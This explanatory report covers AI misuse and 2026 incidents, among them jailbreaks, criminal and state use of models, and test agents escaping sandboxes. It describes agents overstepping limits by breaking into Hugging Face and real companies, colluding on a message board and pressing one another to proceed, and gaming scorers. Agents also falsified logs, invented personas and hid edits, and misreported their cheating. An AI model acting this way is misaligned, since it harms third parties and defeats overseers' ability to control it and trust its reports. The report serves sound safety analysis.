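Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. Dolly, a small model from 2023, answered 86% of Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions without any jailbreak. Newer open-weight models refuse some requests, but in tests by the UK's AISI, breaking them took about one-fifteenth of the effort needed for closed models. In AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past these refusals.

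In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 at Anthropic. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques itself, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, found similar weaknesses in other open-weight models.

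The success rate matters mostly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a company's servers or don't know how to modify it, because others can train the refusals away.

Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This gave some defenders a short head start, but the controls stopped mattering once anyone could download the weights.

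Developers of closed models can give defenders a longer head start. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April, and that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived. They also acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 to secure their own systems.

### A patch or a recall

A jailbreak may let an attacker use the newest closed model within days of its release, but that access can end as soon as the provider fixes the jailbreak. The attacker could instead wait months for a less capable open-weight model, which they can keep permanently.

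GPT-5.5 is an example of both routes. After the UK institute jailbroke GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI could update the model's safeguards. But GLM-5.3 later gave nearly the same hacking skill to anyone who could download and run it, and no update to GPT-5.5 could change that. GPT-5.5's safeguards then did much less to keep that skill from attackers.

### What slows open-weight models down

The price of using these models isn't much of an obstacle. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Ament, Edelman and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to develop working attacks on six versions of a web browser for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal group could easily afford that, though it might put off someone who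 was only curious.

Running a large model privately takes powerful computers and someone who can operate them. People with only a home computer usually have to wait until a smaller model performs as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year. A capability may therefore reach well-funded groups several months before it reaches most individuals.

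Open-weight models may also be less useful in practice than their scores suggest. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of what it was doing in a long task. If it lost track, better software around the model might help. AISI thinks its own setup led it to slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do.

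High scores can also be misleading. Z.ai reported that its model GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws, but Epoch AI's broader index ranks it below GPT-5.5. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the model cheated in an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular. But Irregular also found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks, so cheating doesn't account for all of its ability.

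### Access and actual harm

None of these researchers counted how many people use a jailbreak or an open-weight model to cause harm. Shen and colleagues counted the accounts that shared jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues used votes to estimate popularity, and the lag estimates come from comparing test scores. One person could use a copied jailbreak in hundreds of crimes, while thousands of others try it out of curiosity. The forbidden questions in Shen and colleagues' study also covered legal advice, political lobbying and pornography, so a successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily involve anything dangerous.

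Providers could estimate misuse of closed models from their records, though they would miss cases they failed to recognise. Nobody has similar records for models running on private computers, so as misuse becomes easier, it may also become harder to count.

Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the effect of GLM-5.3 is hard to judge. More than a month after its weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argues that releasing the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing risks without causing a disaster. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

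A few weeks later, companies disclosed a wave of serious software flaws and reports of hacking increased. Lambert largely kept his view but wrote that he was nervous about it. A disclosed flaw doesn't show which model, if any, found it, and defenders often find flaws before attackers do. The increase could reflect more attacks, better defence, or both.

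## Recorded misuse by criminals, spies and armed groups

Criminals, government spies and at least one terrorist organisation have used AI models in real operations. AI companies uncovered some of these cases by examining how customers used their models. Security firms learned of others from attackers' files, and one researcher interviewed former fighters. People do get past safeguards and cause harm, but it is often hard to tell how much of the harm depended on AI.

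### Extortion of at least 17 organisations

One criminal used the coding agent Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). The targets included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The agent helped break into networks, picked out valuable data and wrote notes threatening to publish it. It also analysed victims' finances to decide how much to demand. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin.

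The criminal got this help by lying about the purpose of the work. The stolen data included medical records, bank details and Social Security numbers. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid. It banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity and gave technical details to partners.

Anthropic argues that one person using AI can now have the impact of a whole criminal team. The attacker it describes probably wasn't a beginner, though, because they gave Claude Code their preferred attack methods to follow. AI may well have let them attack more organisations in less time, but Anthropic doesn't estimate what they could have done without it.

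The same report describes North Korean workers who depended on AI much more heavily. They used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities, to earn money for the country's weapons programmes. They seemed unable to do basic technical work or write professional messages without it. About 61% of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps. Such requests contain no harmful content for safeguards to block, so this kind of misuse doesn't need a jailbreak.

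### Espionage against about 30 targets

Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The spies misled Claude into treating the attacks as defensive work. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity lasted so long, then spent ten days working out its extent while banning accounts and notifying victims.

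Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the spies had to check its results.

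The 80–90% figure measures how the group divided the work, which is different from uplift. A well-funded state group could probably have carried out many of the same attacks with more staff or time.

Security specialists criticised the report for leaving out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that an attack leaves behind. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can search their own systems for these traces to find out whether the same attackers have been there. According to CyberScoop, the researcher Kevin Beaumont also argued that existing tools could do what the report described, and that outsiders had few ways to check it. Others objected that Anthropic gave no evidence for blaming China. Anthropic had not replied to these critics when IBTimes UK published *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot,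 But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*.

Anthropic has since partly answered the complaint by publishing indicators for several newer campaigns in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Microsoft had separately described a technique used in one of them. But these disclosures don't help anyone check the 2025 case, which the newer report attributes to a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign. The break-ins are plausible, but the attribution to China and the 80–90% estimate still depend on Anthropic's own account.

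### What former Boko Haram members described

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support their case for urgency with reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, trains its members to jailbreak AI models. The reports come from a study by Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

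Former members of both main factions said that foreign jihadists had taught selected commanders to use AI. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Both factions also set up special units that asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models for help with explosives, captured weapons and attack plans, and passed the answers to commanders. ADF Magazine reports that commanders also asked how to get motorcycles across the trenches around military bases. The models sometimes refused, but trained users found ways around the refusals or switched accounts.

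Some former fighters said AI had led to more powerful bombs and better-coordinated attacks. Juelich did not measure these improvements or claim that the attacks would have been impossible without AI. AI's contribution is especially hard to separate from that of the foreign trainers, because such networks have long passed on weapons skills and battlefield tactics too. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center also points out that a model's answer can sound useful but be wrong, in which case it provides no uplift.

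The study is good evidence that an armed group organised jailbreak training, since members of two rival factions gave similar accounts. It is weaker evidence about what the jailbreaks unlocked, because it relies on people's memories and some accounts may be second-hand, as ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools. The training that members of one faction described took place between 2023 and 2025, so the study provides little evidence about the best safeguards of late 2026.

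### Russian-speaking criminals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks for hacking. In the best documented case, one Russian-speaking man used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini. The security company Trend Micro found his files after he accidentally left them exposed online, and describes the case in *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*.

The man ran a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers, where he posed as a patriotic American veteran to defraud them. He used Gemini to write posts, manage his servers and help guess passwords. He hijacked 29 website administrators' accounts, broke into at least one company and emptied at least one cryptocurrency wallet. Trend Micro calls him low-skilled and says his financial gains appear limited. The Hacker News' *Russian-Speaking Hacker Uses Google Gemini CLI to Control Botnet* (2026) reports that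 a later analysis of 200 logged sessions found he also controlled eight computers at dental clinics.

This is strong evidence because the investigators could read what he asked and what Gemini did. It shows a jailbroken model helping an unskilled man commit many small crimes.

Evidence about other Russian speakers is thinner. Cyber Security News' *Russian Hacker Jailbreaks Claude* describes a man known as "Trim" who posted what he claimed were methods for getting past Claude's safeguards on a criminal forum, where people have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI (2025) reports banning ChatGPT accounts that Russian-speaking criminals had used to try to develop malware. It linked the accounts to criminal groups because the users had posted about their work in the groups' Telegram channel.

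### Less skill or less labour?

Anthropic's September 2026 report argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including these four:

| Attackers | Targets | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking activist | 42 targets connected to European politics; got into at least 14 | Records of party donors and members, and a mailbox of 15,000 messages |
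| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Students' and citizens' personal data |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group | Software companies, an airline and others | In one breach, data from about 200 of a software company's customers |
| A Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations | Over 300,000 national identity records and mail from at least eight organisations |

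The activist's campaign fits the argument best. Working alone, the activist found and exploited a previously undocumented flaw, and built a search engine that exposed people connected to a political movement. But the activist may have been skilled already, and Anthropic doesn't show what he or she could have done without Claude.

The report gives less evidence that AI replaced expertise in the other cases. One of the students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and the Russian group had the skills of a state intelligence operation. AI clearly saved these attackers a great deal of labour. In one attack, ShinyHunters went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

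Cisco's security researchers studied AI logs that hackers had accidentally exposed and found that experienced hackers benefited considerably, while novices struggled to get beyond building tools, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). One hacker, whom Cisco judged to be a novice or intermediate programmer, still managed to scan 9,180 computers and steal passwords and code from 54 systems, a success rate of about 0.6%. Automated scanning takes so little effort that even a low success rate can produce dozens of victims.

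### Cases where AI added little

A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the most dangerous work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. It does not claim that the researcher intended harm. The safeguards reduced uplift in this case but did not stop the work altogether.

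Propaganda often failed for a different reason, the lack of an audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. AI made the articles cheap to produce, but few real people seem to have paid attention to them. DW reports that in Finland, a 16-year-old used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto before stabbing classmates in May 2025. The manifesto may have mattered to him, but he didn't need it to carry out the attack.

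Google's early-2026 threat report found that AI had not yet transformed what state-backed hackers could do, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. It also found that a criminal product advertised as a custom hacking AI actually ran on public models, including Gemini. Google says it disabled resources attackers were using and improved its classifiers and model.

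A model can also help cause widespread harm while doing something that looks innocent. A Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 fictional people on dating apps, while telling customers that everyone was real. In two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions resembled those for an ordinary companion app. Anthropic reviewed a sample of the conversations and says Claude stayed in character in nearly all of them. In some, users disclosed serious illness or distress.

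### What case reports cannot show

An AI company can see only what happens on its own platform. Between December 2025 and January 2026, a hacker stole sensitive data from Mexican government agencies with help from Claude, which had refused at first. The hacker switched to ChatGPT when Claude reached its limits, according to HEAL Security, so neither company's records would contain the whole operation. The security company Gambit uncovered the operation from conversation logs.

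When a model refuses a request, the misuse can move somewhere the model's developer can't see. Anthropic found a service for biologists that sent requests to another company's more permissive model when Claude was likely to refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the service, but its operator was back within days.

Running an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no records with a provider, so defenders have to detect misuse from its effects. For example, The Record reports that researchers discovered malware that used an open-source model to generate commands, and that they linked it to Russian military intelligence. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that criminals can still buy jailbroken models and AI hacking services on underground markets.

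Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. It has a reason to publicise alarming cases, because they make its models look powerful and its investigators effective, but it also has reason to keep quiet about embarrassing failures. Outside investigators' evidence is instead biased towards careless hackers. Cisco and Trend Micro learned about hackers who had exposed their own files, and more careful hackers may also be more successful.

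None of these reports gives the total number of attackers, attempts or victims. If a company publishes ten cases one year and twenty the next, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators. Anthropic came closest to a systematic count when it searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions. It found about 35 biological research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even this search covered only one kind of user on one company's platform. Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake sexual images are well documented, but that little is known about how common or severe they are.

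Case reports also lack a comparison group, so uplift trials are still necessary. ShinyHunters would have stolen data without Claude, though perhaps from fewer companies.

### Why have there been so few catastrophes?

People have shared jailbreaks since late 2022, yet no recorded case of misuse has caused harm close to the scale of a pandemic or a long national blackout. Sceptics can reasonably take this as evidence against the more alarming predictions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Washington think tank CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and warns that claims about terrorists' use of AI often rely on speculative worst cases.

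A simple calculation shows how much the absence of catastrophes can tell us. If such events happen independently and at a constant rate, and none has happened so far, then with 95% confidence:

Highest plausible rate per year ≈ 3 ÷ years observed

Four years without a catastrophe would rule out an average of more than about 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months, but not one every five years, which would still be terrible. The calculation also assumes that the risk has stayed the same, which supporters of faster regulation reject.

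They argue that jailbreaks did little damage in the early years because the models weren't capable enough. There is good evidence for this in hacking. At the start of 2025, AI agents could reliably complete only coding tasks that take a person less than ten minutes, according to Bengio and colleagues. By April 2026, agents in RAND's tests were completing whole chains of attack that some people had failed to finish after eight hours. If only the eight months since April count, the same formula gives an upper limit of 4.5 catastrophes a year, so a record this short offers almost no reassurance.

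Most of the published cases don't involve the newest models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models and attributes this partly to their safeguards, though it could also have missed some cases.

The argument from recent progress is less convincing for biology, where laboratory work remains difficult even with AI help. An attack also requires more than capability. Some former Boko Haram members told Juelich they were open to using weapons that could cause mass casualties, but the group's use of AI remained conventional. There may be very few people who want to cause a catastrophe and have the money, materials and patience to try.

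The argument that the latest models are too new for the lack of disasters to be reassuring could also become impossible to disprove. Someone could have made it in 2023 or 2024 and could make it again after every release, so it needs a deadline. Anyone can now download an open-weight model with nearly the hacking skill of GPT-5.5. If serious attacks haven't become noticeably more common or more damaging after such models have been available for a year or two, the sceptics' case will be considerably stronger, at least for hacking.

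## AI systems that left their test environments in 2026

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack, whereas people chose the victims in the recorded cases of misuse. Most of these attacks happened during tests of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK government disclosed such cases between July and September.

### Two smaller escapes

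In the first escape, in April, a researcher challenged an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to break out of an isolated system and send a message back, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. News Trends' *Alarm as Unreleased AI Breaks Free During Safety Test* relays press reports that it also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had requested. Because the researcher asked for the escape, it is evidence of skill but not of disobedience. The posts are more worrying, if the second-hand reports are accurate.

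On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The company had built the model to work for long periods without handing control back to a person. According to the technology vendor Enterprise DNA, the model was told to post its results on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but other instructions in the task pointed to a public GitHub page. In under an hour, the model found a flaw in the sandbox and used it to post its work to GitHub. OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored some of it under tighter controls. Conflicting instructions are a mundane reason for breaching a security barrier, and similar conflicts are probably common in office work.

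### The attack on Hugging Face

The next day, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious case. It had been testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret code. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI says it never intended to release the second model, which did most of the damage.

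OpenAI had lowered the safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The sandbox was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but they shared a service that supplied software packages. Agents that were stuck began using that service to leave each other messages.

Many of the agents were stuck because their tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

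The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. They then found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and discovered further flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the company's servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one server to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

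They also attacked OpenAI. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to part of its cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI says the attacks did not affect customer data or its products.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first said they were trying to steal the test's answers. But within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks. A published paper about ExploitGym suggested that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each code. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

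Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. When one paused over this, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they examined.

The evidence for the breach is unusually good because the victim detected it independently. On 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions and said it suspected an AI agent. The account of why the agents attacked is less certain. Wijk and colleagues, who work for METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read roughly 1,300 very long records. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave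 them about $400,000 of free access to its models for the work and could remove confidential material from their report.

### How OpenAI missed the warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission; around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
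| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the package service, and OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
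| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

If staff had stopped the tests and investigated the message board after the 27 June alert, two weeks before the break-in, they might well have prevented it. The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. One team had seen agents using the board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

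OpenAI's training may have made the behaviour more likely. In one training run, agents increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden files and ways around restrictions. Some scored highly after doing so, which would teach a model to do it again. The company also found that agents became more likely during training to share information without permission, perhaps because it had trained them to cooperate on other tasks.

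Hugging Face's staff stopped the attack on their systems without OpenAI's help. The attacking models had few safeguards. When the staff tried to analyse the attack with the public versions of American frontier models, however, the safeguards got in the way, so they used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*.

### Cases that came to light afterwards

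The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations. In each, Claude was told that it had no internet access and instructed to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that provided the tests.

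The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs of this test, its reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but it continued. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
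- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It partly changed its mind in September, after finding a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Mythos 5, for example, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed parts of its run with clearer signs that the internet was real, it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually kept attacking when researchers replayed its run.

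On 28 July, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving a test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people online to pressure the maintainer into approving the code. When somebody challenged it, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

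More cases involved Irregular. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had also got online during one of Irregular's tests and broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta reported a similar case the next day. According to Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, Google confirmed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during tests at Irregular. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found publicly available login details in the other two. Google disclosed this only after a newspaper asked. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) also lists Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, among the companies whose agents escaped.

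In early September, researchers reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages to a public German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names. The agents shared test answers and discussed ways around their restrictions, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about this for weeks. Researchers then found agent activity on 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, according to Fortune (2026).

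On 24 September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal on 18 June. The portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information. The prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report it. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no sign of a break-in. By 1 October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

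### Broken barriers and open doors

Reports often call all of these events escapes, but models broke through a barrier in only some of them:

| Case | How the model got out | What it did outside |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Broke the barrier, as instructed | Contacted the researcher and reached the internet |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Broke the barrier | Posted its work on GitHub |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym agents | Broke the barrier | Broke into Hugging Face |
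| Anthropic's four incidents | People had left internet access open | Broke into real organisations |
| OpenAI and Meta models at Irregular | People had left internet access open | Broke into a website and a company |
| UK institute's test | Staff had allowed internet access on purpose | Tried to plant malicious code |

AISI says its case was not a sandbox escape. The three break-ins by Google's model probably belong with the other cases at Irregular, but it is less clear how that model, or the agent that reached the Australian portal, got online.

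Breaking through barriers is much better evidence of skill. OpenAI's agents found unreported flaws in software that other companies use and combined them to attack a working business. In its first three incidents, Claude used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

The open-door cases instead show how a capable model behaves when a mistake gives it access to real targets, and how poorly protected some of those targets are. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed the attack. A company that doesn't detect a model breaking in with basic methods isn't ready for a criminal using the same model.

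Several cases that look independent also share one cause, Irregular's misconfigured environment, which affected models from at least three developers. Counting each case as a separate discovery about AI would therefore overstate the evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that Anthropic's incidents are a problem with the supply of tests. But the misconfiguration doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company.

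Many of the cases involved impossible or broken tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, and in some of UK AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI warns that this isn't a complete explanation, because agents misbehaved in some runs even when they had what they needed. Still, giving agents a way to report that a task is impossible seems an easy precaution.

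### Incident figures that measure different things

Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs. One incident involved four runs, so six runs in total led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The UK institute, AISI, found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, almost 2,000 times Anthropic's rate. But Anthropic counted successful break-ins across a huge variety of tests, while AISI also counted attempts, in one difficult exercise with internet access. The gap between the rates therefore doesn't show how much more dangerous AISI's models were.

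Even a very low rate can produce many incidents. A company that ran a million tests like those in Anthropic's first review could expect about 43 runs that led to a break-in. That review also missed a set of records that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no further cases as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because most of those records came from work in which Claude had little opportunity or reason to attack anyone.

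The 1.5% escape rate for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from tests that a model can't solve without escaping, so it can't be compared with a rate across ordinary tests. Such results also depend heavily on the model and the test. When Anthropic simulated one of its incidents, with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, they always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, which makes it hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

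The largest number comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a late-September Axios article reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Nobody has said how many runs the investigators searched, so the rate of incidents is unknown. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, according to the excerpt reproduced in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes them as episodes in which models behaved in unexpected ways, a much broader category than breaking into a company, so an agent that reads a public website without permission and an agent that takes over a server might each count as one incident.

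None of these numbers measures how often an ordinary user's agent will attack someone. To estimate that, researchers would need to sample ordinary use and apply one definition of an incident throughout.

### How often models cheat, and how cheating spreads

An agent that escapes to improve its test score is cheating in an extreme way, and milder cheating is common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The institute used an AI system to look for this in hacking tests and found that every model it examined had tried it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* and Axios report the rates, which are based on 475 runs for each model:

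| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models but is unlikely to explain the whole gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and suggests that training methods matter more. The rates are lower bounds because the AI system may have missed some cases.

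Most cheating is not an escape, since looking up an answer online counts as cheating even if it does no damage. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs included an attack on a system that wasn't the intended target. That would be roughly 6% of all its runs. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

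Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore still has people review the records by hand before it publishes results, which gets harder as agents work for longer and in greater numbers.

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another during the Hugging Face attack. Some stopped working on their own tasks to gain access and collect credentials that might help the group. Wijk and colleagues report that some agents ran experiments that would give the others useful information, at the risk of failing their own tasks. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then using the message board were taking part in the attack.

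These agents had separate tasks and were supposed to work alone, but once they could read each other's messages, hundreds of them could use a shortcut that one had found. Many were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board, so the attack doesn't show how many started cheating because of others. Even so, a safety test that measures how often a single agent cheats may underestimate how often agents in a large group will.

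### From an escape to misuse

The attack on Hugging Face came from a test in which OpenAI had turned off the classifiers, launched tens of thousands of agents and let many of them work for days. The research model that led the attack was never available to the public, and OpenAI has since restricted access to it. The evidence therefore doesn't support the conclusion that anyone with a chatbot can now break into a company like Hugging Face.

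The safeguards on public products would also have helped. Anthropic tested its own afterwards and found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Both companies knew in hindsight what to look for, and an attacker trying to fool the safeguards would be harder to stop than an agent that had no reason to.

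GPT-5.6 Sol is the most direct link between the breach and the public, because people could already use it with its safeguards on. One of its agents reproduced an attack that the research model had worked out and ran code on another Hugging Face server. A skilled attacker with the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave report might have gotten some of the same help from GPT-5.6 Sol. But repeating an attack that another agent has shared takes less skill than discovering it, and an outsider running hundreds of agents against a company would risk losing their account.

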